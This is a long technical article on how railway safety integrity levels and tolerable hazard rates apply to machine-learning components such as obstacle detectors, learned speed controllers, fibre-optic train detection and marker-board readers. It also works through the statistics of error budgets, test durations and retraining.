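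To check the results, the team estimated how often today's drivers fail, using two sources. The first, a 1993 German dissertation by Hinzen, gives error probabilities by type of task, conditions and driver stress. Its figures deliberately overstate human error, which is cautious when a human is the safeguard but makes the standard too lenient when a machine is measured against human performance, so the team halved them. The second, RARA, is a method from Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board that also allows for mistakes in perceiving and reacting.

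For an obstacle on open track that a driver can clearly recognise, the halved Hinzen figure is 1 error per 1,000 cases, and RARA gives about 3 to 9 per 1,000. When it is not immediately clear whether an object matters, RARA's error probability rises as high as 1, and the two methods differ by up to a factor of 100. Hinzen's method largely ignores perception, which is the main difficulty here.

The project's validator, TÜV Rheinland, compared the tolerable rates with these estimates and with accident statistics, and found that they agreed in order of magnitude, which was all the team had asked for. However, a SIL band is one order of magnitude wide, so the comparison can show that SIL 3 is roughly right but can hardly exclude SIL 2.

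### Hourly rates

Rangra and colleagues set a similar tolerable rate for freight trains, 10⁻⁷ per hour, according to Gleirscher and colleagues. Both groups identify this rate with SIL 3. Rangra and colleagues reason that a freight train's collision with an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train's. That is true of the people on board, but a pedestrian is in the same danger from either train. Read strictly, EN 50129's table puts a rate of exactly 10⁻⁷ at the bottom of the SIL 2 band and only lower rates in SIL 3, so a supplier would want the contract to name the level as well as the rate. Gleirscher and colleagues use 10⁻⁷ as the target for their own design and expect that future standards will not be stricter.

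EU law contains numbers of its own. In 2015 the European Commission added harmonised design targets to its common safety method, the procedure by which railways assess the risk of a change. The targets apply to failures of functions in electrical, electronic and programmable systems:

- If a failure can lead directly to an accident that typically affects a large number of people and kills several of them, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour or less is sufficient.
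- If it can lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, 10⁻⁷ or less is sufficient.

These are the strictest targets that one member state may normally demand before it recognises an assessment made in another. As with any SIL, the supplier must also follow the prescribed development methods. "Directly" means that no further failure is needed for the accident to happen. For a failure that does not lead directly to the accident, the railway may use a less demanding target, provided it shows that other barriers keep the system equally safe.

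A collision with one person fits the second target, 10⁻⁷. If a passenger train hits a lorry and derails, many people may die, so the first target, which is a hundred times stricter, fits. The same camera and network might have to detect both people and lorries. A supplier could meet the stricter target for all obstacles, or split the task into two functions, each with its own rate, and detect heavy obstacles by other means.

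Assessors can disagree about whether a missed lorry leads "directly" to a derailment. Once the lorry is standing on the track, no other failure is needed for a derailment. But a lorry normally gets there only if its driver ignores a warning, breaks down on a crossing or passes a defective barrier, and often the train could not have stopped in time anyway. An assessor who gives credit for this can accept a weaker target than 10⁻⁹, and ATO-RISK, which also gives credit for barriers, goes no higher than SIL 3. Assessors who reject such credit would ask for SIL 4. Rosić and colleagues found collisions with heavy fixed obstacles to be very rare, which supports the weaker target, although that rarity depends on the other safeguards continuing to work.

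### As good as a driver, a fixed rate, or no harm

Tagiew and Balaji, like Rosić and colleagues, prefer to use the driver as the benchmark. Under the EU's safety method, a railway may compare a new system with an existing one that has similar functions and interfaces and works in similar conditions. Tagiew and Balaji argue that a driver can serve as this reference, and report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. A radar or a laser scanner is a different kind of input, so a supplier who adds one needs a further argument that the system is at least as safe. The case is therefore easiest to make for a detector with much the same weakness in darkness as the driver.

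A detector that only matches a driver's eyesight does not replace everything the driver does. *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (Winkler-Höhn, Lauer and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from DB InfraGO, the German Aerospace Center and other organisations, points out that drivers also feel and hear when the train has hit or run over something. Cameras have blind spots close to the train, so a driverless train might carry on after a collision without anyone knowing. The team ran vehicles over bones, roof tiles, a bicycle and other objects, and found that acceleration sensors could detect this on smooth, well-maintained main lines but much less reliably on rough branch lines.

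*safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), a talk about a German research project on driverless regional trains, translates the driver's performance into a requirement that the perception system miss no more than 1 per cent of the obstacles it encounters. Zeller cites ATO-RISK and further analysis as the basis for this figure. The project chose a probability per encounter instead of an hourly rate because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. The 1 per cent limit is slightly more lenient than RARA's range for a driver facing a clearly recognisable obstacle.

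Converting one kind of target into the other requires the number of encounters per hour. The Serbian survey allows a rough estimate. Its 68 drivers had about 1,480 years of experience between them and reported 308 collisions and near misses with people. Assuming each drove 1,000 hours a year, a driver met a person in danger about once every 5,000 hours. Multiplying this frequency by the share of people the system misses gives the hourly rate of false negatives.

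| Benchmark | People missed | Misses per hour | SIL band |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU target for accidents with many victims | 1 in 200,000 | 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |
| EU target for accidents with few victims; Rangra and colleagues | 1 in 2,000 | 10⁻⁷ | Boundary of SIL 3 and SIL 2 |
| Driver, clearly recognisable obstacle (RARA) | 1 in 340 to 1 in 120 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 to SIL 1 |
| safe.trAIn | 1 in 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |

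The encounter rate could easily be wrong by a factor of several, since it rests on memory and leaves out people whom nobody regarded as being in danger, but the second and last rows differ by a factor of 20. A detector as good as a driver would fall well short of the hourly target for a single death, so a supplier would have to build something considerably better than a driver to meet it. Much of the disagreement over the SIL is about whether a railway should have to make that improvement to remove the driver.

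The German operating rule that the driver must prevent harm contains no number. Zeller cites it from Deutsche Bahn's guideline 408.2341 in English as "prevent harm from the train", which could mean harm that the train causes or harm that it suffers. He seems to mean harm that it suffers, since he links the rule to the passengers on board and adds that protecting people on the track is probably necessary for public acceptance. The rule would then require a detector to find trees, rocks, lorries and other trains, but not pedestrians. If the rule also includes harm that the train causes, it covers everyone on the track, including the trespassers whom ATO-RISK left out of its risk estimates.

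Neither reading can be met as an absolute duty, because at 120 km/h a driver who reacts perfectly to a person 240 metres away still hits them. The rule works for human drivers because an investigator can judge afterwards whether the driver acted as a competent person would have. A manufacturer needs that judgement before the train runs. Zeller's project therefore derives the kinds of obstacle to detect from its two safety objectives, protecting passengers and protecting people on the track, and the permitted share of misses from the comparison with a driver.

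## Machine learning in speed control, train position and train completeness

Engineers disagree about the safety integrity level for obstacle detection because they give different amounts of credit to whatever else might prevent the collision. The level for any learned function in signalling depends on what a wrong output can lead to and what else would prevent the harm, not on how accurate the model is. A neural network that drives a train under ATP can stay at Basic Integrity, while one that detects which stretches of track are empty needs SIL 4, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

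### A learned controller for the run between two stations

A metro train can run between two stations in many ways and still arrive on time, but some use much less energy than others. Engineers can calculate the best pattern of accelerating, coasting and braking with dynamic programming, which splits the run into small steps and finds the lowest-energy way to complete the journey from each step. The calculation needs an accurate model of the train and the line. If the train is heavier than the model assumes, the pattern is no longer the best, and the software has to recalculate it.

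Masafumi Miyatake and his doctoral student Mingyu Lyu, of Sophia University in Tokyo, published an alternative in *IEEE Access* in March 2026. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a score. According to the university's Japanese press release, *リカレント強化学習により都市鉄道の省エネルギーな速度制御を実現* (2026), their network takes as input the remaining distance and time, the current speed and speed limit, the distance to the next change of limit, and the limit after that change. It outputs a command for traction, coasting or braking.

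The six numbers do not include the gradient, the train's resistance or the delay before the motors and brakes respond. The network therefore has a memory component, called long short-term memory (LSTM), which carries information from one moment to the next. If the train has gained less speed than usual under the same traction, the network can respond as if the line were climbing.

Before trial-and-error training began, the network was trained to copy speed profiles from dynamic programming. A network that skipped this step eventually reached a similar score, but learned more slowly and erratically. A safety filter between the network and the train alters any command that would break a speed limit, leave too little distance for braking or exceed what the motors and brakes can do.

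The controller was tested in simulation on a section of about 2,000 metres, with a speed limit of 80 km/h and a target time of 140 seconds. The line falls at a gradient of 1.8 per cent over the first 300 metres and rises at the same gradient over the last 300.

| Controller | Energy for the run |
|---|---|
| Dynamic programming, with complete knowledge of the train and line | 13.63 kWh |
| Dynamic programming, with a conventional controller that follows the calculated profile | 14.12 kWh |
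| Learned controller with memory | 15.18 kWh |
| Learned controller without memory | 26.58 kWh |

The memory clearly matters, since the network without it used 75 per cent more energy. But the learned controller used about 7.5 per cent more than the conventional one, so the case for it depends on how well it adapts when conditions change. In Sophia University's English release, *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026), Miyatake says the algorithm could adapt to a wide range of tracks and trains. The Japanese release lists tests with varying train parameters, sensor noise and random changes of speed limit as future work. Until somebody publishes those tests, a railway has little reason to prefer the network.

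### What train protection does for the controller

If the network commands full traction as the train approaches a curve with a 40 km/h limit, ATP brakes the train. The stop is uncomfortable and the train is late, but it does not derail.

ATP's protection against overspeed does not depend on how often the network commands excessive speed. If ATP fails dangerously once in 10⁹ hours, an uncontrolled overspeed can begin at most that often, even if the network commands excessive speed on every run. A better network would make the accident rarer, but the safety case does not need to rely on that improvement. The network can therefore stay at Basic Integrity, where EN 50716 makes no recommendation against machine learning.

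European railways have written this division of labour into their specifications. EUG, an association of railways that use the European Train Control System (ETCS, Europe's standard ATP), states in its *ERTMS/ATO Operational Requirements* (2023) that ATO is "not a safety critical system". ATO may drive only where ETCS guarantees safe movement, and the railway must assign to another system any safety requirement that automatic driving creates.

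The safety filter in the Sophia design cannot take over this role in its current form. An assessor would give it credit only if its developers had built it to the required SIL and it did not rely on the same measurements as the network. If both used one speed sensor and that sensor read 20 km/h too low, the filter would approve a command it should have blocked. In service, such a filter would mainly help keep the train away from the point at which ATP intervenes.

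ATP protects the train only if the controller cannot interfere with it and no single error affects both. EUG requires ATO to take train data from the on-board ETCS equipment, so a fault in ATO should not corrupt the data that ETCS uses. But if somebody enters the braking performance of a light train for a heavy one, ETCS will calculate braking distances that are too short, and ATO will receive the same wrong data. Europe's Rail accepts ATP as full protection against overspeed and running past a movement authority, provided the input data are correct.

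Independence is also not quite enough if the protective system has a defect that only certain requests trigger, because a controller that makes many bad requests is more likely to trigger it. Gabler and Hiremath discuss this problem in *Missing the Mark?*, a paper from the Australian consultancy Acmena, for automatic route setting, the software that asks the interlocking to set routes according to the timetable. The interlocking rejects unsafe requests, but if the software keeps sending them, the interlocking may eventually accept one. Suppliers have dealt with this by developing conventional route setting to SIL 2 and keeping the rate of repeated unsafe requests caused by hardware failures below 10⁻⁶ per hour.

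A learned version could not meet the software standard's requirement for readable and understandable source code. Gabler and Hiremath suggest two ways around this:

- a second, SIL 2 interlocking with different logic, which checks every request before it reaches the real one
- a SIL 2 monitor that switches the AI off if the interlocking rejects more than one request in 24 hours

Either approach would leave the AI without a safety function. The industry has tended to avoid both for conventional software because of their drawbacks. Switching the AI off also passes its work to human controllers, who make mistakes. A railway could apply the second approach to a learned speed controller by counting how often automatic train protection (ATP) has to brake the train.

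The argument for Basic Integrity becomes weaker when the driver leaves the cab. EUG's railways have agreed their requirements only for GoA 1 and GoA 2 and include those for GoA 3 and GoA 4 for information. Europe's Rail analysts studied the higher grades, starting from the EU's harmonised targets and relaxing them only where a fully independent barrier would help. The designers had assumed that the driving module could be at Basic Integrity, partly to keep it compatible with GoA 2, but the analysts could not confirm the assumption.

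Besides choosing a speed, the module starts the door sequence, requests the holding brake, checks whether the train may depart and reacts to slippery rails. Doors that open on the wrong side can kill somebody even when the train is stationary, and sudden braking can throw a standing passenger to the floor even when the train is within the speed limit. A supplier of a learned controller would do well to limit the network to traction and braking and leave the other tasks to conventional software.

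### A wagon on a section reported clear

Signalling divides the line into sections and normally admits one train at a time to each. A track circuit passes a current through the rails and detects a train when its wheels short-circuit that current. An axle counter counts the axles entering and leaving a section. Both tend to fail on the safe side. A broken wire in a track circuit makes the section appear occupied, and if 40 axles enter a section and 36 leave, the section is still treated as occupied.

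Fibre-optic sensing could replace axle counters. A device sends laser light through a fibre beside the track, a passing train shakes the fibre, and a detector measures the resulting changes in the light. A trained model can estimate the train's position, speed and length from these changes. Railways are interested because axle counters are expensive to maintain and have no other use, and because continuously tracking the rear of each train would let the next one follow more closely.

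The length matters because the signalling has to know that a train is complete, meaning that it has not left any wagons behind. A parted coupling normally opens the brake pipe and stops both halves of the train, but a crew may also leave a wagon behind after shunting, or somebody may have closed a valve in the pipe. The hazard then develops as follows:

1. A freight train leaves a section, but its last wagon remains there.
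2. The wagon stands still and hardly shakes the fibre, so the model has to infer its presence from the fact that a shorter train left than arrived.
3. The model misjudges the length and reports the section clear.
4. The interlocking has no other source of information and allows a route through the section.
5. ATP receives a movement authority for the section and lets the next train run through it at line speed.
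6. The train hits the wagon, because at 120 km/h it needs about 760 metres to stop and its driver is unlikely to see the wagon in time.

Every later safety system in this sequence works correctly. ATP catches a speed controller's mistakes by checking the controller's output against information of its own, but here that information contains the model's mistake, so ATP enforces a wrong permission. A collision with a passenger train could kill many people, and no reliable safeguard remains to prevent it, so the EU's target of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies, and with it SIL 4. The axle counters had to meet the same requirement, and so must whatever replaces them.

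Gabler and Hiremath show how a railway might divide up such a requirement. They assume that a line's whole signalling system may fail to detect a train at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, and divide this limit equally among 70 units.

| Equipment | Units | Share of the tolerable rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Interlockings and object controllers | 8 | 5.71 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Axle counters | 60 | 4.29 × 10⁻⁸ |
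| Power supply | 1 | 7.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Communication equipment | 1 | 7.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Power and communications count as one unit each because the other equipment falls back to a safe state without them. Each axle counter is allotted 7.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below the range that EN 50129 allows for a single function, so a real project would need a different division or an additional safeguard. The developer of a fibre system that replaced all 60 counters might claim their combined share, which lies in the SIL 3 band. But one flaw in the system's model could then cause any of the 60 sections to be wrongly reported as clear, and the EU target would still imply SIL 4.

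The share also gives an idea of how accurate the model would have to be. If ten trains an hour pass through all 60 sections, the model decides 600 times an hour that a train has left a section. If every premature decision counted as dangerous, it could be wrong at most about once in 14 billion decisions.

Checking train completeness is less demanding on its own. If a train leaves a wagon behind once in 10,000 hours, the same budget allows the model to miss about one such wagon in 2,300. The railway would have to show, and keep showing, that wagons are left behind this rarely.

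A camera on the train can also estimate position by recognising known objects beside the line. If it mistakes one object for another and places the train too far ahead, the signalling may release track the train still occupies. A forward-facing camera does not show the last wagon, so checking train completeness would need a separate device.

### Train protection that reads marker boards

Gabler and Hiremath know of no ATP or interlocking that uses AI, and find it hard to see what a conventional one would gain from it. Their example is therefore a simple railway run on train orders, where a controller gives each driver permission to go as far as a named place. A camera and an image recognition model read the existing distance markers to locate the train, and the point indicators to find out which way the points are set. The system stops the train before points that are set the wrong way.

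The required safety integrity level depends on how far the railway relies on the system. If drivers keep all their present duties, the system catches some of their mistakes, and Gabler and Hiremath think a railway could arguably introduce it as an improvement without showing that it meets a numerical target. If the railway relies on the system to enforce movement authorities, nothing else catches its errors, so it needs an objective measure of safety.

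For that case, they would hold the hardware to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour and develop the conventional software to SIL 4. They would give the model a safety performance indicator, a measurable target that engineers can check before and during service. They take this concept from a 2022 book by Philip Koopman. For example, the model should fail to read a marker board correctly in no more than 0.001 per cent of third-of-a-second intervals. They equate this with about 9.26 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour, which would satisfy SIL 4.

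This conversion is wrong because it divides 10⁻⁵ by the 10,800 intervals in an hour, giving 9.26 × 10⁻¹⁰, when it should multiply. An error that can occur in every interval becomes more likely over an hour, so the correct rate is about 0.1 per hour, or one failed reading every nine hours. The mistake makes the system look more than 100 million times safer than the indicator implies. With the correct conversion, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow the model to fail in only about one interval in ten trillion.

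The multiplied figure is too pessimistic, because a board is in view for only part of the time and the camera takes several pictures of it. Suppose the train passes 80 boards an hour. If mud on a board spoils every picture of it, the chance of missing the board is no lower than the chance of missing it in one picture, and the train misses a board about once in 1,250 hours. If the errors in successive pictures are unrelated, it misses far fewer. The danger also depends on what the train does after a miss, since it could measure distance from its wheels until the next board. A misread board is probably worse than a missed one, because it gives the train a wrong position that looks valid. Converting the indicator into a failure rate per hour requires assumptions on all these points.

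Gabler and Hiremath also propose an in-service indicator, under which the system may fail to enforce a movement authority at most once per 100 million train kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h, that is one failure in 2 million hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. In their example, the hardware must therefore fail 500 times less often than the system as a whole.

They conclude that tolerable hazard rates remain useful for setting targets, whatever the technology, and that SILs remain useful for the conventional parts around an AI component. The component itself needs an additional measure, such as a performance indicator, linked to the hazard rate and monitored in service. A model that keeps learning would need periodic recertification, much as drivers take refresher courses. They acknowledge that collecting enough data before service is difficult, but think this can be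 overcome because suppliers face a similar problem when they validate braking curves for freight trains of varying weight. That comparison is optimistic, because engineers can use physics to predict how weight affects braking but have no such law for how dirt or low sun affects a neural network.

They also warn that a stopped train is not always safe. A model that detects obstacles or boards that are not there could stop a heavy coal train on a gradient where it cannot restart, or a passenger train in a tunnel.

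For the near future, they advise letting AI mature in functions without a safety role and surrounding it with conventional controls that can take over the safety function. A learned speed controller under ATP already fits this advice, but the marker board reader does not, because on that railway it would itself be the train protection.

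## Counting a model's errors against the failure budget

Gabler and Hiremath would give a learned component its own performance indicator, separate from the SIL of the conventional equipment around it. Braband and Schäbe had already proposed a simpler approach in 2020. They would set aside part of a function's allowance for dangerous failures to cover the model's wrong answers, treating the model as another component that sometimes fails. Engineers normally assign the whole allowance to hardware failures because they leave software out of the calculation.

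They justify this by treating training as curve fitting. Fitting a straight line to a set of points means estimating two numbers, a slope and an intercept. A neural network fits a much more complicated curve with many more numbers, but in both cases an assessor can ask how far the fitted curve may lie from the true one and how often it will give a wrong answer.

Four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973 illustrate the risks of relying on summary statistics. All four have the same fitted line and the same summary statistics to at least two decimal places. On a plot, one is an ordinary scatter around a line, another is a smooth curve, another is a straight line with one stray point, and in the last a single distant point fixes the slope. An engineer who looked only at the statistics would accept the fitted line for all four. A plot exposes the problem when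 there are two variables, but a data set of camera images has too many variables to plot this way.

Braband and Schäbe also rely on a 1989 theorem by George Cybenko. It implies that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. They conclude that a developer could choose such a network and justify its size by a convergence criterion. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, and the theorem doesn't specify how many examples would be enough.

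### One measurement and two groups

Their worked example is small enough to calculate by hand. A device takes one measurement, X, of each object and sorts the objects into "left" and "right". In both groups X follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with means m_L and m_R and standard deviations σ_L and σ_R. The device answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z, and "right" otherwise. For a railway, "left" could mean that somebody is on the track and "right" that the track is clear. The two error probabilities are:

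α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)

β = Φ((z − m_R) / σ_R)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its mean. In the railway case, α is the probability of missing a person and β is the probability of a false alarm. If the threshold lies 1.96 standard deviations above the mean of the left distribution, α is 1 − Φ(1.96), or 0.025.

The developer does not know the means and standard deviations and has to estimate them from examples. With n examples of the left group, the estimates m and s will differ somewhat from the true values by chance, so Braband and Schäbe replace them with the least favourable values that are still plausible:

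highest plausible mean = m + t × s / √n

highest plausible standard deviation = s × √((n − 1) / c)

The values t and c come from Student's t and chi-squared tables, chosen so that each bound has a probability γ of being wrong. The paper's text specifies an upper bound on the left mean, but the formula beneath it gives a lower bound, which would move the groups apart and understate the error. The figures below use the upper bound.

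For a SIL 1 function that is rarely called on, IEC 61508 allows a probability of failure of 0.1 per demand. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the model, and divide the model's half as follows:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

The term 2γ covers the chance that either of the two bounds is wrong, in which case the calculation assumes that the device misses everybody. Adding γ to α treats γ as a probability about the true mean and standard deviation. The paper acknowledges that this is a Bayesian reading, which needs a suitable prior.

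The distance from the estimated mean to the threshold, counted in estimated standard deviations, must then be at least:

t / √n + 1.96 × √((n − 1) / c)

With 100 examples this comes to 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19, or about 2.6.

Braband and Schäbe leave the SIL 4 calculation, where the limit is 0.0001 per demand, as an exercise. The same split allocates 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the model, so α is 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ and γ is 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The factor 1.96 rises to 4.06, and both bounds widen because each may now be wrong only about once in 80,000 times.

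| Examples of the left group | Distance to the threshold at SIL 1 | Distance to the threshold at SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.6 standard deviations | 11.4 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 4.1 |

If the railway holds false alarms to the same limit as misses, the two means must be twice as far apart, which is about nine standard deviations at SIL 4 with 1,000 examples of each group. Higher safety levels also require more examples. With the threshold five standard deviations from the mean, SIL 1 requires ten examples and SIL 4 about 370. If the threshold is less than 4.06 standard deviations from the mean, no number of examples is enough for SIL 4, and the developer needs a better sensor.

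When a few hundred examples appear to be enough for SIL 4, nearly all of the evidence comes from the assumption of a normal distribution. A sample of 370 measurements will usually contain none more than about three standard deviations from the mean, so nobody has observed the region where the misses occur. If the true distribution were logistic, a bell curve that is hard to distinguish from the normal one in a sample of this size, a threshold 4.06 standard deviations from the mean would let through about 25 times as many misses as the calculation allows.

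Without an assumption about the shape, the developer has to count errors. To support the same α with the same confidence, the device would have to classify 146 people correctly in a row at SIL 1, and about 424,000 at SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the developer knows the true model. They also want developers to disclose the model to the assessor and use only simple types, because more flexible models are harder to analyse.

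### How long a test has to last

The alternative to analysing a model is to run it for a long time and observe no dangerous failures. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). A test supports the claim that the rate is below λ with 95 per cent confidence if a system that was really as bad as λ would get through it at most one time in twenty:

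e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 2.996 / λ, or about 3 / λ

If no dangerous failures occur during the test, the factor is 3 for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6 for 99 per cent. One dangerous failure raises the 95 per cent factor to 4.7, according to the chi-squared formula explained in Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*.

The table below applies the rule to the highest rate in each SIL band, for an assumed fleet of 100 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year with the same detector.

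| Level | Highest rate per hour | Failure-free train-hours | Years for one train | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 60 | 0.6 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 600 | 6 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 6,000 | 60 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 60,000 | 600 |

If the hardware takes half of the allowance, as in the example with one measurement, the times double.

Braband and Schäbe's own figures are 3 × 10⁶ hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4. The figures differ by a factor of only 100, although the two levels are a factor of 1,000 apart, because the SIL 1 figure uses the strict end of its band, 10⁻⁶, and the SIL 4 figure uses the lenient end. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) and *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, an earlier paper by Schäbe and Braband (2015), use the lenient end throughout,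 which gives 3 × 10⁵ for SIL 1. According to Analog Devices, the table in IEC 61508 uses the strict end, which gives 3 × 10⁶ for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁹ for SIL 4. A supplier could defend either convention, but the strict one suits a component that may use only a tenth of its function's allowed failure rate.

An older edition of EN 50129 recommended 1 million hours of operation, over at least two years, as evidence of high confidence by use at SIL 3 and SIL 4. By the rule above, a million hours without failure supports a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only SIL 1, so this evidence could only have supplemented the prescribed methods. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message on a system safety mailing list, reports that most of those discussing a revision of IEC 61508 thought it implausible that companies would have enough data even for SIL 2.

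Staging encounters can greatly shorten the testing of obstacle detection, because most train-hours contain no obstacle and test very little. At the rough rate derived from the Serbian survey, one person in danger every 5,000 hours, the 30 million hours for SIL 3 contain about 6,000 encounters. A test team could stage that many in 1,000 hours at one every ten minutes. But the staged encounters would have to resemble real ones in clothing, posture, weather and background, and 6,000 pictures of the same ten actors would count as far fewer than 6,000 encounters. Hourly and per-demand limits can also give different SILs. At one encounter in 5,000 hours, IEC 61508's limit of 10⁻⁴ per demand for SIL 4 becomes 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is only SIL 3 in the railway table.

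*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) makes perfect failure detection a condition of any claim based on a failure-free record. A detector that runs in the background while a driver drives will produce long records with no known misses, partly because the driver will also miss some of the people it misses, such as someone who steps back behind a bush.

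### Systematic for one picture, random over many

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which a trained network may not have, since its errors are systematic in the sense of EN 50129. A network whose weights stay fixed after training does not behave randomly, although Braband and Schäbe wrote in 2020 that the software itself does.

Schäbe and Braband give a better explanation in their 2015 paper. They divide all the input sequences a program could receive into a very large set that it handles correctly and a small set that it handles wrongly. If the inputs arrive at random and rarely fall in the small set, failures occur as in a Poisson process, irregularly but at a constant average rate. This requires the individual errors to be rare and independent of each other, and the mix of inputs to stay the same over time.

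The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its software faults appeared only if the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators could type that fast only after some practice, so the inputs that triggered the fault became more common as the staff gained experience, although the overdoses looked random to an outsider. A failure rate measured in the first year would therefore have underestimated the later rate.

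How often a railway camera's detection network misses people depends on the conditions it operates in. Suppose it misses one person in 10,000 in daylight and one in 50 after dark, and 1 per cent of encounters happen after dark. Overall, it misses about one person in 3,300. If a new timetable raises the share of encounters after dark to 10 per cent, it misses about one in 480, a sevenfold increase with no change to the network's weights.

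Ladkin therefore insists that the inputs in future service have the same distribution as those in the test, not just a similar one. He gives the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The service record a customer receives usually includes no operation in this mode. If a new customer's inputs are identical to those in the record except for that one combination, the software will fail repeatedly.

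An operational design domain (ODD) helps only partly, because it limits which conditions occur but not how often. A line can stay within its ODD while the share of its trains that run at dusk doubles. The supplier could claim a rate for the worst condition in the ODD, so that changes in how often each condition occurs would no longer matter. But each condition would then need its own full test sample, so ten conditions would need ten times the testing. The mix within a condition can also still shift, for example when a new kind of scooter becomes popular.

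Braband and Schäbe (2022) argue in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* that an error found during validation will recur with the same data and probably with similar data, which "could be interpreted as a systematic error". They ask whether a railway may put a system into service knowing that certain inputs produce wrong answers, should exclude those inputs and similar ones, or should require validation without errors. They conclude that it will probably have to tolerate some errors, and therefore a certain hazard rate. Yet they also call the AI non-deterministic and give this as the reason to assign it part of the tolerable functional failure rate.

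The assignment does not depend on that reason. A rate measured over a stable mix of inputs is meaningful whether or not the calculation is deterministic, and people on the track are equally at risk from a burnt-out chip and an image the model gets wrong. A practical objection remains. Suppliers of conventional software normally correct a dangerous fault once they know about it, so an assessor may ask why a neural network should be allowed to keep its known faults. EN 50129 offers no answer because it sets no rate for such faults. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German research project ExamAI, considers new tables of techniques for AI, graded by SIL. It finds that these techniques would have to work as well for AI as the existing ones do for programmed software, and that this is hardly achievable in practice.

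### Retraining restarts the count

A supplier who corrects an error by retraining the model can no longer rely on the earlier test results. Schäbe and Braband say that a component usually has to count as a different one once its bugs have been fixed. This rule can be too strict for conventional software, because an engineer who changes three lines can often show that the rest behaves as before. But retraining can change every weight in the network, so a model that has learned to recognise people with umbrellas may start to miss cyclists it used to detect.

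If the supplier retrains the model for the fleet of 100 trains once a year, no version accumulates more than 500,000 hours. By the 3 / λ rule, that many hours without a failure support a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1. The count restarts with each new version, so service experience cannot support SIL 2 for this fleet, however many years it runs.

Recordings reduce the loss. The detector's output hardly affects what a forward-facing camera sees, so the supplier can store the pictures and run a new model on all of them overnight. But Braband and Schäbe require that validation data play no part in training. Developers most want to train on the pictures that exposed an error, and once they do, those pictures no longer count as test evidence.

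Evidence gathered before the test can also shorten it. Ladkin and Littlewood point to work that combines a service record with independent evidence that a program has no faults. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, from the design and the proofs, that a program contains no dangerous fault, and otherwise assumes the worst case, a failure rate at the limit. A test of 0.75 / λ, a quarter of the usual time, then gives 95 per cent confidence. At 80 per cent prior confidence, the test takes 1.6 / λ.

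This works for an interlocking, whose developers can prove properties of its logic, but not for a neural network that misses some people in every test, because the assessor knows it has faults. Prior evidence for a learned model would have to be about how high its error rate is, and there is no agreement on how much credit an assessor should give to good results on earlier versions or other lines.

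### The challenge with red and green points

Braband and Schäbe ended their 2020 paper with a research challenge. A developer receives a number of points in a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, and knows nothing about how they arose except that the decision is safety-related. The challenge is to find assumptions under which the developer can make a safety argument according to a recognised standard, and a way to check those assumptions in practice. They argue that if nobody can do this for objects described by two numbers, nobody should expect to do it for camera pictures.

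In 2021 Siemens posed the challenge as a game in a student competition. An assessor secretly chooses a region of a square and a probability distribution, draws points at random, and colours those inside the region red and the rest green. A safety expert trains a model of any kind on the points and must give an upper bound on the probability of misclassifying the next one. Calling a red point green is dangerous, like driving past a red signal, while the opposite error only causes delay. The target was 10⁻³, which Siemens thought might be sufficient for safety-related uses but far too lenient for safety-critical ones.

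The conditions were generous, since every label was correct, the classes did not overlap and the distribution never changed. Thirty-two teams entered, and none could show by argument that it met the target. When the organisers tested the models on new points, more than half the results were worse than the teams' own estimates. A few teams did reach the target in the test, some only because their models stopped at so many green signals that no railway could have used them. Neural networks did no better or worse than older methods.

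Much of the failure comes from how much data the error bounds require. The smallest data set had about 1,000 points, and even if a model classified 1,000 new points without an error, the 3 / n rule would support only an error bound of 3 × 10⁻³. The general error bounds from statistical learning theory are weaker still, because their main term shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data. Most teams also avoided assumptions that would have helped, even where the points looked evenly spread over the square and a simple test could have confirmed it.

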